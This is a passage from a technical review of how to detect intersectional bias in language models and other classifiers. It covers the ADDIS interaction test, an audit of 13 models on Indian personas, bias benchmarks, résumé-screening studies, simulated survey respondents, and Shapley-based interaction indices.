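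The repaired rule still misses interactions because it measures a group's distance from the population average instead of from the additive prediction. If a group is 5 points from the average, moving it 1 point farther in the same direction makes the distance 6, but moving it 1 point at a right angle makes the distance only 5.1. When the researchers added an interaction of 0.4 standard deviations in the direction of the group's existing shift, the repaired rule found it 43% of the time and ADDIS found it 38% of the time. When the interaction was at a right angle to the shift, the repaired rule never found it, while ADDIS found it 53% of the time. With nine or more traits, most directions are close to a right angle to the shift, so the right-angle case is more typical.

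The 84% figure favors ADDIS because the planted pattern copied interactions that ADDIS had already flagged in real answers. Rahul and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. But ADDIS also did well when they chose the groups at random. With five interacting groups, it found 95% of interactions of one standard deviation on the trait scores, 52% at half a standard deviation and 2% at a fifth.

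The three rival methods also test for departures from additivity: per-item regression, MAIHDA (the multilevel model described in the previous section) and PERMANOVA. Per-item regression tests each question separately for an interaction. PERMANOVA tests a whole pair of attributes, such as gender and sexual orientation, at once and can't identify which combination interacts.

Real questionnaire answers are whole numbers, and this caused problems for every method. The table shows the results after the researchers rounded the artificial answers to a questionnaire's categories and planted interactions of two standard deviations.

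| Method, on rounded answers | Datasets with a false flag | Planted interactions found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADDIS | 20% | 78% | 72% |
| Per-item regression, standard version | 100% | 86% | 20% |
| Per-item regression, allowing unequal noise | 99% | 59% | 20% |
| MAIHDA | 97% | 76% | 28% |
| PERMANOVA | 73% | 73% | 2% |

Rounding can create an interaction in the recorded answers even when the underlying effects are additive. Suppose a persona's underlying score is 2.2, each of two attributes adds 0.2, and scores above 2.5 round up to 3. Either attribute alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. This is another interaction that depends on the scale.

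The 20% rate for ADDIS excludes flags on groups where rounding alone creates a detectable interaction. Counting those flags as false, as a literal reading of the pre-registered plan requires, raises the rate to 40%. When the researchers kept the rounded noise but made the group averages exactly additive, the rate fell to between 3.0% and 6.5%. So the test works on whole-number answers, but some of the interactions it detects are created by rounding.

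ADDIS isn't always the best choice on unrounded answers either. When an interaction affected only one question, ADDIS found it 53% of the time, because averaging over dozens of questions diluted the effect. The version of per-item regression that allows for unequal noise found it 97% of the time, but only about half of its flags were correct.

### Auditing 13 models

Rahul and colleagues then ran ADDIS on 13 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, Phi and Qwen families, the largest with 24 billion parameters. Their dataset, IndiPersona, contains 10,000 Indian personas that vary in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion and caste. A short scene, such as people waiting for a ferry, introduces each persona with one sentence per attribute. The model then rates the persona on 82 questionnaire items, such as "This person is the life of the party". The researchers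 analysed the ratings both separately and combined into nine trait scores, including anxiety, depression and the "Big Five" personality traits.

On the trait scores, ADDIS flagged an average of 22 of the 738 pairs of attribute values, or 3.0%. On the separate ratings, it flagged 55, or 7.5%. The common rule with shuffled identities flagged 52 pairs on the trait scores, or 7.1%, but ADDIS also flagged only about nine of those. The 3.0% is not an estimate of how many pairs interact, because ADDIS missed most small interactions in the benchmark.

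Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation make up less than 2% of the pairs but a third of the flags on trait scores. Transgender and queer interacted in all 13 models, as did transgender and heterosexual, while man and queer interacted in 12. The common rule missed the interaction between transgender and heterosexual in 12 of the 13 models.

These three findings partly overlap, because one strong interaction distorts the additive predictions for other groups that share one of its attributes. When the researchers added a regression term for the combination of transgender and queer, the combination of man and queer stayed significant in only four of the 12 models.

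On average, the models rated queer transgender personas as less anxious and more extraverted, agreeable and empathic than adding the two labels' separate effects would predict. The effect on any one trait was small. For anxiety, it was typically 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 21. Being rated less anxious than predicted also isn't obviously a harm. ADDIS measures whether two attributes interact, so a group it doesn't flag can still get much worse ratings than everyone else.

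The direction of the interaction also depended on the prompt's wording. In a check on 12 models, seven rated queer transgender personas as less anxious than predicted under the original wording, but only five did so under one rewording and one under another. Which combinations interacted was more stable. At least two of four key combinations of gender identity and orientation still interacted in ten models under one rewording and in eight under the other. An auditor who used a single prompt could identify the right group but misjudge whether its labels strengthen or weaken each other's effects.

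Flags on single pairs need the same caution. When the researchers tested five of the models on 5,000 new personas, only about half of the flagged pairs were significant again, though the three main pairs nearly always were. Some pairs probably lost significance because the sample was smaller. The scenes also affected the answers more than identity did. Ignoring them raised the false-positive rate to as much as 23.5% in one model, but including them in the regression largely fixed this and kept nearly all the flags.

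The design has two limits. First, ADDIS tests only pairs, so a flag could come from an interaction among three attributes. In the benchmark, it detected planted three-way interactions only when they were large, and only by flagging pairs within them. Second, some personas are unrealistic, such as men described as lesbian and children with a stated sexual orientation. This happened because the researchers assigned all attributes independently, except for religion, which follows caste, to make every group large enough. ADDIS flagged the pair man and lesbian in nine models on the trait scores, perhaps because the models reacted to the contradiction. None of the three main pairs has such a contradiction.

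### Changing two labels at a time

Caste has so many values that most caste groups were too small to measure well. ADDIS could not test 47 combinations of caste and class because each had fewer than 50 personas, and no pair involving caste was significant in more than four models. Rahul and colleagues therefore wrote four versions of the same persona: the original, one with the first label changed, one with the second label changed, and one with both changed. They measured the interaction with the same contrast that Kanubala and Valera applied to four approval rates. Nothing else about the persona changes, so the labels must cause any interaction in the model's answers. They used two small changes, one in age and one in class, to estimate how large an interaction to expect from labels that should barely interact.

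| First label | Second label | Median size of interaction | Models exceeding the yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man to transgender person | Heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 |
| Man to woman | Heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 |
| Brahmin to Dalit | Rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 |
| Adult to senior citizen (yardstick) | Middle to upper middle class | 0.47 | n/a |

The first row confirms the main result of the audit. The third row shows an interaction that ADDIS had too little data to detect. Compared with the additive prediction from the two labels, the models tended to rate poor working-class Dalit personas as more conscientious, less extraverted and less neurotic. This doesn't mean that they rated these personas above rich Brahmins.

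The caste result may be partly due to rounding. Going from rich to poor is a much bigger step than going from middle to upper middle class, and bigger steps push more answers across a category boundary or to the end of the scale. The researchers checked their three main pairs, which did not include caste and class, with a statistical model designed for ordered categories, and the direction of the interaction stayed the same.

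Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025) use the same four-version design in an alternative method, *HInter*. They tested 18 language models by swapping identity words in text, and report that 14.6% of the inputs they generated exposed intersectional bias. They also report that 16.6% of this bias was "hidden" from tests of one attribute at a time, meaning that swapping both words changed the model's answer but swapping either word alone did not.

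The rounding example above fits this definition, even though its underlying effects are additive. When Rahul and colleagues applied the rule to their own personas, it flagged all four rows of the table in every model, including the yardstick. It also flagged nearly every question in simulated data with purely additive effects. *HInter* can still find inputs that make a model change its answer, as its designers intended, but the share of hidden bias does not measure how often attributes interact.

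### Simulated survey respondents

An additive prediction is a realistic baseline for people's survey answers. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, analysed 15 waves of a Pew Research Center survey panel in the US. They measured how far the answers of groups such as Black Republicans differed from those of the whole population. For groups defined by two attributes, the difference was very close to the sum of the differences for each attribute alone.

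They then asked eight language models to simulate the same groups, and found that the models mostly behaved as if the prompt had mentioned only one of the two attributes. To show this, they compared each model's error for a pair of attributes with its errors for the single attributes. If a model used both attributes, its error for Black Republicans should resemble its error for Black people plus its error for Republicans. For GPT-4o-mini, one of the single errors matched the pair's error better than the sum did in 78% of cases, and for the other models this figure was between 75% and 81%.

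This raw figure needs calibration for the same reason that the excess does. Taking the better of two single errors gives an advantage over the sum, so it will sometimes beat the sum by luck. In artificial data, a single error beat the sum 40% of the time when the errors truly added and 84% of the time when the model used only one attribute. GPT-4o-mini's 78% is therefore much closer to the result for a model that uses only one attribute.

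This can be consistent with the small number of interactions in the IndiPersona audit, because the two studies make different comparisons. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compare prompts that mention two attributes with prompts that mention one, while every IndiPersona prompt mentions six. If each extra label weakens the effects of all the others equally, the separate effects in IndiPersona are already weakened and can still be additive. ADDIS would detect a label that matters only alongside certain others, but it would not detect a uniform weakening, because all its personas have the same number of labels.

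## What changes in language models when a second identity is mentioned

The four-version tests in the previous section changed only the identity words in a prompt, so any systematic change in the answers must have come from those words. Testing two added identities takes four prompts: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both. Many published experiments leave out at least one of these prompts, so they show that adding an identity changes the answers but not whether two identities interact.

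### Adding a label and swapping one

A prompt that mentions no identity can be a misleading baseline, because a model may react to the presence of any label. If a model raises a résumé's rating by 3 points when one label is added, whichever label it is, and by nothing more when a second is added, the additive prediction for both labels is an increase of 6 points, but the actual increase is 3. The auditor would find an interaction of minus 3 points unrelated to race or gender. Swapping labels, as the audit of Indian personas did when it changed Brahmin to Dalit, avoids this problem because all four prompts mention both attributes.

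Some models rate a résumé differently when a name is added, whether the name is male or female. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one Gemini model rated an underqualified résumé lower with a name than without one, and one Claude model rated a well-qualified résumé higher.

### Adding identities to existing bias tests

*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added identities to 22,763 existing test items that each concerned one attribute. The resulting benchmark, ComFair, came out in October 2026 and has 479,066 new items. A typical source item describes a man and a woman and asks which of them wants to study science. The language model GPT-5.2 rewrote it to describe an Asian man and an Asian woman. Both people are given the same added identity, so the correct answer doesn't change.

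GPT-5.2 also checked the pairs and rejected any whose content had changed or whose description made no sense, such as "child female employee". Two experts then reviewed a random 10% of the remaining items and passed 93.5% of them. At that rate, about 31,000 of the items are flawed.

The benchmark has four tasks. In Recognition, the model decides whether a sentence expresses a stereotype, and in Selection it chooses between answers. Zhang and colleagues scored both with F1, which is 1 for a model that makes no mistakes. In Continuation and Conversation, the model writes text, and GPT-5.2 rates it for bias from 0 to 100. The table shows the range across ten models when "White" or "Black" was added to an item about gender.

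| Task | Score before | Change with "White" | Change with "Black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition (F1) | 0.47 to 0.89 | −0.12 to +0.07 | 0.00 to +0.17 |
| Selection (F1) | 0.78 to 0.99 | −0.02 to +0.02 | −0.01 to +0.03 |
| Continuation (bias score) | 10.6 to 34.1 | +1.0 to +11.4 | −9.2 to +4.5 |
| Conversation (bias score) | 3.8 to 8.2 | −1.7 to +0.6 | −2.6 to +0.8 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the largest contrast in Recognition, with an F1 of 0.47 on the original items, 0.35 with "White" and 0.64 with "Black". Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the same pattern. Perhaps these models recognise a stereotype more easily when the sentence mentions a group that people often stereotype.

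Averages like these can hide many changes in individual answers. Zhang and colleagues define *aggravation* as the share of originally correct answers that become wrong when a second identity is added, and *masking* as the share of originally wrong answers that become correct. When they added "White" to the gender items in Recognition, the F1 of Llama 3.3 70B rose by only 0.002, but 21% of its correct answers became wrong and 22% of its wrong answers became correct. Across the ten models, aggravation ranged from 0% to 52% with "White" and from 0% to 36% with "Black". Masking ranged from 0% to about 50% with either word.

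In Selection, aggravation stayed below 3% for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, where it was nearly 10%. High masking rates in this task mean little. For example, GPT-5-mini's rate was 100% with "White", but the model had made very few mistakes to begin with. For the two writing tasks, aggravation and masking refer to the average size of the increases and decreases in the bias score, not how often they happened.

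Some of the change may have nothing to do with identity. Zhang and colleagues ran each item once per model, so they can't say how many answers would have changed on a second run. They did test a neutral word, "standing", on five models, and it changed average F1 by −0.008, compared with +0.025 for "White" and +0.102 for "Black". They describe this as a test on Selection, but it can't have used the same items as the main Selection results, because GPT-5-mini gained 0.20 with "Black" in this test and had already scored 0.988 out of 1 in the main results.

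The before and after scores also don't always cover the same items. When "female" was added to items about race, none of Qwen3-8B's Recognition answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, yet its reported F1 rose by 0.023, which could not happen with identical items. Qwen3-8B's F1 did not change when "White" or "Black" was added to gender items, so the Claude result probably doesn't have this problem.

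The Continuation results are more robust for the comparison between "White" and "Black". GPT-5.2 rated the text from all ten models as more biased with "White", and human raters agreed for all ten. It is less certain whether "Black" raised or lowered bias relative to the original prompt. GPT-5.2's bias scores rose for six models, but Zhang and colleagues also give scores from a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for four of those six, and those scores fell in all four cases.

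Zhang and colleagues report that adding attributes, especially several, often makes the ranking of models unstable. Their published scores for "White" and "Black" on gender items show a milder effect, with rank correlations that we calculate at 0.83 to 0.98 across the four tasks (1 means an unchanged order). In Selection, DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner moved the most, falling from fourth place to eighth with "Black", although its F1 dropped only from 0.968 to 0.956. Models with scores this close can change rank without a meaningful change in behaviour.

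ComFair measures a model's sensitivity to an added identity. It compares a prompt about gender with a prompt about gender and race, but lacks the matching prompts with race alone and with neither, which are needed to estimate the result if the two effects simply added together. A high aggravation rate therefore doesn't show that the attributes interact.

In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) made different use of one of ComFair's sources, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). They asked six models about two people who differed in both attributes, such as a Black man and a White woman. Half the questions contained the answer, and the rest gave too little information, so the correct answer was "unknown".

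| Accuracy | Race and gender | Race and socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|
| Too little information, Llama 3 | 24% | 46% |
| Too little information, other five models | 99% to 100% | 82% to 91% |
| Answer given, Llama 3 | 74% | 67% |
| Answer given, other five models | 84% to 93% | 69% to 75% |

On questions about race and socioeconomic status, all six models were 10 to 18 percentage points less accurate when the correct answer went against a stereotype. Boufaied and colleagues report the opposite for race and gender in five of the six models, but their table may contain a mistake. For each model, it gives the same value for accuracy on counter-stereotype questions and for the bias score, although the two are calculated differently.

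Each model also answered 448 of the questions 20 times each. On average, Llama 3 gave its most common answer in 73% of runs, while Gemma 3 did so in over 99%. A single run of a paired prompt can therefore mislead an auditor far more with Llama 3 than with Gemma 3.

This study can't test for an interaction either, because Boufaied and colleagues removed the BBQ questions about two people who differ in only one attribute, such as two women of different races. Those questions would show each attribute's separate effect.

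### Résumés that cross race and gender

Hiring experiments come closer to the full four-way test, because a first name and surname can signal race and gender together. Three large ones differ in what they ask the model to do:

- An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score résumés for entry-level jobs.
- Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview.
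- Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate a salary.

| | An and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Keita and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | About 361,000 résumés with random work histories | 24,024 matched sets of four profiles | 2,484 résumés in 12 versions each |
| Identity cues | Name | Name | Name, title, pronouns, affiliations, descriptive words |
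| Gender gap | Women +0.45 points out of 100 | GPT-3.5: men +1.9 percentage points. Ten of 12 later models: women +0.2 to +5.8 | Men +1.0% to +2.8% |
| Race gap | Black applicants −0.07 points | GPT-3.5: white applicants +2.1 percentage points. Later models: no clear gap, or Black applicants +0.4 to +3.0 | Varies by model |

An and colleagues give each group's difference from white men and no interaction term, but their figures are enough to calculate one.

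| Score relative to white men | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | −0.303 |
| Women | +0.223 | +0.379 |

If the two separate effects simply added up, the figure for Black women would be −0.080. It is actually +0.379, so the interaction is +0.459 points, larger than any single difference in the table. An interaction this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference for white women was significant at the 0.1% level, so its standard error was at most about 0.07. With groups of equal size, the standard error of the interaction would be 1.4 times that, or about 0.1.

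Changing the scale would not remove this interaction, because race has opposite effects for men and women. A Black-sounding name lowered men's scores by 0.30 points and raised women's by 0.16. This is close to fairness gerrymandering in a real model, because the two effects nearly cancel and a race-only audit would find a gap of 0.07 points, which was not significant at the usual 5% level.

The researchers later extended the experiment to five models. Their summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), reports that all five favoured women and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

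Gao and colleagues had each model judge the same profile presented as a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. Their data could be used to estimate the interaction between race and gender, but they report the race gap and the gender gap separately. They also found that models favouring Black names tend to favour women's names. This correlation between models doesn't show an interaction within any one model, because a model could favour both and add the two preferences.

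Keita and colleagues report that men's versions got higher average salaries than women's in each of six racial groups, though the size of the gap could still depend on race. In a check of whether models recognised the intended group, four models identified the Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab versions almost every time but the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. The comparison of Black and white applicants is therefore closer to one between Black applicants and applicants of unstated race.

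The results differ on who benefits, even for the same model: GPT-3.5 favoured women in the first study and men in the second. One study used scores and the other yes-or-no answers, and one gave each applicant a random work history while the other compared identical profiles. The prompts also differed, although An and colleagues got similar results when they added detailed job descriptions. With so many differences, these two papers are not enough to identify which one explains the conflicting results. The conflict also weakens Gao and colleagues' conclusion that bias reversed after 2023, since GPT-3.5 is the only model from 2023 in their sample.

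The kind of decision seems to matter as well. GPT-4o-mini picked the woman 54.8% of the time when *Fragile preferences* had it choose between two candidates. But when Keita and colleagues had it act as a recruiter, it estimated salaries $899 higher on average for men. Some of this salary gap comes from wording, because they described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, they varied these descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded descriptions raised the estimated salary in every test. The name, title and pronouns had a clear effect in only half of the tests, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

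Systems that don't use a model's judgement can behave differently again. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes an experiment in which Wilson and Caliskan ranked résumés by how closely their text matched a job description. Keita and colleagues report that this method favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases.

### Simulated people who keep only one identity

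Companies and researchers also use language models to stand in for people, especially for groups that ordinary surveys barely reach. A single wave of a major US survey panel, for example, includes only about thirty Black Republicans. The risk is that simulated groups mostly behave as if they had only one of their two attributes, as Rennard and Xypolopoulos found (see the previous section).

Real opinion is much closer to additive than GPT-4o-mini's answers are. For groups with at least 100 respondents, the sum of two separate effects matched the real answers better than either effect alone in 44% of comparisons. Because of sampling noise, a perfectly additive population would score only 49%. GPT-4o-mini scored 9% on the same comparisons, where a perfectly additive version of the model would score 30%.

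The models often kept the wrong attribute. They kept the one that mattered more to real people in 53% to 58% of cases, barely above the 50% to 52% expected by chance. The five models with full data kept race 9.5 percentage points less often than its real influence would justify, religion 5 points less often, and gender 12.5 points more often. Telling GPT-4o-mini to combine both identities, or to reason step by step, made almost no difference, and both instructions made Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly worse.

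A model that uses only one of two stated identities could distort an audit. Suppose satisfaction with a service is 10 points below average among Black customers and 6 points below average among older customers, and the effects add. Older Black customers would then be 16 points below average. A model that uses only race would put simulated older Black customers 10 points below average. The auditor would understate their dissatisfaction by 6 points and would also find a 6-point interaction that exists only in the simulation.

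Rennard and Xypolopoulos estimated the answers of groups defined by two attributes more accurately by adding each attribute's separate effect in real survey data than by simulating the group with GPT-4o-mini. On average, about 6% of respondents would have to change their answers for the additive estimate to match the real group, compared with 24% for the simulation. Adding the model's own single-attribute answers did not help, because those were already inaccurate. An auditor can't use this method to look for interactions, since it assumes there are none. The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions that Americans answered between 2017 and 2021, and the effects may be less additive in other populations.

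The answers alone don't show whether a model fails to represent the second identity or represents it but gives it little weight. Rennard and Xypolopoulos leave this question open, but researchers could investigate it by comparing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt. If the model represents identities as separate directions that add up, "Black Republican" should shift the activations by about the sum of the shifts that "Black" and "Republican" each produce. A match would suggest that the model represents both identities and that one loses its influence later in the computation. Even with a match, the effects on the answers might not add up, because the model converts activations into probabilities through a nonlinear function.

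At least in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, most of the under-representation of race comes from the original training on text. In Llama 3.1 8B, race was already under-represented by 10.8 points before the developer trained the model to follow instructions, and that training barely changed the figure. Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern.

### From prompts to deployed systems

A paired-prompt experiment gives good evidence that identity words change a model's output under that prompt, but the effect on applicants depends on how the employer uses the output. An and colleagues found score differences of less than half a point out of 100. The resulting differences in hiring chances vary with the cutoff score. If an employer accepted everyone scoring 80 or more, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to be hired than white men, white women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4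 points less likely.

Instructions that work in a simple test may also fail in practice. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias prompts stopped working once realistic hiring details were added. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

When a system compares applicants with each other, the order they are listed in can affect its choice far more than their identities do. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time when the two candidates differed in gender, and 93.6% when they didn't. An employer who always listed applicants alphabetically could create a gap between groups with different surnames, even if the names themselves had no effect on the model's choices.

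Matched résumés also leave out many of the differences between real applicants. The researchers keep education and work history identical so that any difference in the model's output must come from the identity cues. Real applicants from different groups often have different schools, job histories and career gaps, which can reveal the same information as a name. If the output doesn't differ between matched résumés, the test rules out only a direct reaction to the cues the researchers tested.

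## How feature attributions divide a joint effect

When race and gender affect a prediction jointly, SHAP splits the joint effect between the two attributes. The explanation can therefore be identical to that of a model that adds separate effects for race and gender.

### Two models with the same explanation

SHAP is built on a function *v*(*S*), the model's average prediction when the features in a set *S* keep the person's own values and all other features vary as they do in the population. With no features in the set, *v*(∅) is the average prediction for everyone. With all of them, it is the prediction for this person. The Shapley value of feature *i* averages the change in *v* when *i* joins each possible set of other features:

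φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *d* is the number of features and |*S*| is the number in the set. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With only gender and race, there are two orderings, so

φ<sub>gender</sub> = ½ [*v*(gender) − *v*(∅)] + ½ [*v*(gender, race) − *v*(race)]

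Suppose two models predict the probability that a lender approves an applicant. In both, *s*<sub>1</sub> is +1 for men and −1 for women, and *s*<sub>2</sub> is +1 for white applicants and −1 for Black applicants. The four groups are equal in size.

- Product model: *p* = 0.5 + 0.2 × *s*<sub>1</sub> × *s*<sub>2</sub>
- Additive model: *p* = 0.5 + 0.1 × *s*<sub>1</sub> + 0.1 × *s*<sub>2</sub>

The product model is Lender A with its gaps doubled. Both models give a white man a 0.7 chance of approval. In the product model, knowing only his gender leaves the average prediction at 0.5, so gender contributes nothing if it is added first and 0.2 if it is added second, for an average of 0.1. In the additive model, gender contributes 0.1 in either order. The same calculation applies to race.

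| Applicant | Product: prediction | Gender | Race | Additive: prediction | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Black man | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| White woman | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Black woman | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The white man's explanation is the same for both models, although changing his gender would lower his chance by 0.4 in the product model and by only 0.2 in the additive one.

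A feature's Shapley value is its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik et al., 2025) uses this standard result to compare explanation methods. The lender in the opening section approved 30% of Black women, 30 points below its average. SHAP would assign −12.5 points to gender, which is its marginal effect of −10 plus half of the −5-point interaction, and −17.5 points to race, which is its marginal effect of −15 plus the other half.

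An auditor can tell the two models apart by comparing their explanations for several people. In the additive model, every man gets +0.1 for gender, while in the product model, white men get +0.1 and Black men get −0.1. An auditor can therefore look for interactions by plotting the attributions for one attribute separately for each value of another. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) does this with the COMPAS data on criminal defendants and finds that race has a much stronger influence among men than among women.

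Averaging the absolute values of the attributions loses this information. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) proposes checking demographic parity by the mean absolute SHAP value of the protected attribute, which should be negligible if parity holds. For gender, this mean is 0.1 in both models. But the product model satisfies demographic parity by gender exactly, while the additive model's approval rate is 20 percentage points higher for men than for women.

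### Flat partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To draw one for gender, an analyst sets every applicant's gender to "man" and averages the predictions, then does the same with "woman". In the product model, both averages are 0.5, so the plot is flat. The plot for race is flat too. The model uses only race and gender, but an auditor who relied on these plots would conclude that it ignores both.

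The analyst can fix this by drawing a separate line for each applicant, called an individual conditional expectation curve. When gender changes from woman to man, the line rises from 0.3 to 0.7 for white applicants and falls from 0.7 to 0.3 for Black applicants. A partial dependence plot of both attributes together also works, since it shows all four predictions. With either method, the analyst still has to think of checking the pair.

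### Giving the pair its own number

An interaction index gives a number to a set of features for the effect they have together beyond their separate effects. The Shapley interaction index for features *i* and *j*, as *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) sets it out, is

φ<sub>*ij*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 2)! / (*d* − 1)! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*, *j*}) − *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) + *v*(*S*) ]

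The last bracket is the same contrast that Kanubala and Valera applied to four approval rates. With only two features, there is one term, and its weight is 1. For the white man, the product model gives 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.2, and the additive model gives 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.

These pair values overlap with the Shapley values, which already include the interaction. A version called k-SII removes the overlap by subtracting half of each pair value from the Shapley values of its two members, as *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains. The white man's two explanations now differ:

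| | Gender | Race | Gender and race together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product model | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Additive model | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |

A pair value depends on the starting point, as do the interactions in the opening section, so an auditor should report whether the software compared the applicant with the average applicant or with a particular group.

The sign of an interaction is also easy to misread. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, distinguish the total effect of a set of features from its departure from additivity. In a film review, "bad" and "awful" together make the predicted sentiment more negative, but by less than the sum of their separate effects, so their total effect is negative and their interaction is positive. Likewise, with the lender that cut the odds of approval to a third for each attribute, Black women's approval rate was far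 below white men's, but the interaction in percentage points was positive.

### Why the indices disagree

Different interaction indices give the same values when there are only two features, but not when an interaction involves more features than the indices report. Suppose a model adds 0.12 × *s*<sub>1</sub> × *s*<sub>2</sub> × *s*<sub>3</sub> to a base rate of 0.5, where *s*<sub>3</sub> is +1 for younger applicants and −1 for older ones. For a young white man, the whole 0.12 comes from a three-way interaction. The table shows the values an auditor would get from indices that cover nothing larger than pairs.

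| Index | Each attribute | Each pair | Sum of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values with Shapley interaction index | +0.04 | +0.06 | 0.30 |
| k-SII | −0.02 | +0.06 | 0.12 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | +0.04 | 0.12 |
| Banzhaf | +0.03 | +0.06 | 0.27 |

Only the k-SII and Shapley–Taylor values add up to the 0.12 they are meant to explain. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), the original 1999 index dropped that requirement, and later versions restored it in different ways. The Banzhaf index weights every set of other features equally, while the Shapley versions weight sets by size. All four indices give positive values to pairs that have no interaction of their own, and k-SII also gives each attribute a negative effect that is not in the model.

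Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, prove that the Banzhaf interaction index is the only one that satisfies four conditions they consider natural. Other researchers have proved that the Shapley–Taylor and Faithful Shapley indices are each the only index to satisfy a different set of conditions. These proofs therefore do not settle which index to use, so an auditor should name the index and avoid conclusions that depend on that choice. In this example, every index would support the conclusion that the model combines the three attributes in some way, but none would identify the three-way interaction.

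### Pure, partial and full effects

Functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, separates a prediction into an overall average, an effect for each feature, an effect for each pair, and so on:

*F*(*x*) = *f*<sub>∅</sub> + *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> + *f*<sub>12</sub>

The effect of a set of features is the average prediction with those features known, minus the effects of all its smaller subsets. For the white man in the product model, *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> are zero and *f*<sub>12</sub> is 0.2. Sobol' indices, which divide up variance, come from the same decomposition.

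Fumagalli and colleagues use it to sort explanation methods by how much of the interactions they include. A feature's *pure effect* leaves interactions out and measures what happens when the feature is the only one known. The *full effect* includes every interaction in full and measures what happens when the feature is added last. The *partial effect* includes a share of each interaction, and for a single feature it is the Shapley value. For the white man's gender, the three are:

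| | Pure | Partial (Shapley) | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product model | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Additive model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The Shapley value is the only one of the three that fails to distinguish the models. It also takes the most computation to calculate exactly, because it requires *v* for every set of features, which is about a million sets with 20 features. The pure and full effects need only two values of *v* each. If a feature's pure and full effects differ, it interacts with at least one other feature.

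In a model of Californian house prices, Fumagalli and colleagues found that median income had almost no pure effect on the variance of the predictions but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude.

An auditor can calculate the same quantities for a particular pair of attributes. The pure and full interactions of race and gender each require four values of *v*. In the three-way example above, the pure interaction is zero and the full interaction is 0.12, so an auditor needs both. The calculation takes little enough computation to repeat for every pair of sensitive attributes, even in a model with hundreds of other features. Each value of *v* is an average, though, which Fumagalli and colleagues estimated from 512 background cases.

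### Shapley–Owen effects for a set of attributes

The explanations so far concern one applicant, but Ruess applies the same formulas to the whole population by defining *v*(*S*) as the variance in decisions that the features in *S* account for. The Shapley value of a single attribute is then its share of the variance, and the *Shapley–Owen effect* of a set such as {gender, ethnicity} is the interaction index for that set.

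Gender and race each get half of the variance in both the product model and the additive model, so single-attribute shares cannot distinguish them either. The Shapley–Owen effect of the pair is 100% of the variance in the product model and zero in the additive model. Because this effect measures variance, it does not show which group benefits.

Two inputs can affect a decision even when their Shapley–Owen effect, which measures their interaction, is zero. Ruess is therefore wrong to say that such a decision could be called "completely unbiased" with respect to that set of inputs. Suppose a bank has two branches with equal numbers of applicants, and one branch approves only men while the other approves only white people. The bank approves all white men, half of white women, half of Black men and no Black women. The Shapley–Owen effect of gender and ethnicity is zero, because each decision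 depends on only one of them. Ruess's example is a logical formula with the same structure. In it, the two inputs together account for half of the variance in decisions, and a fairness limit on the pair should use this joint share.

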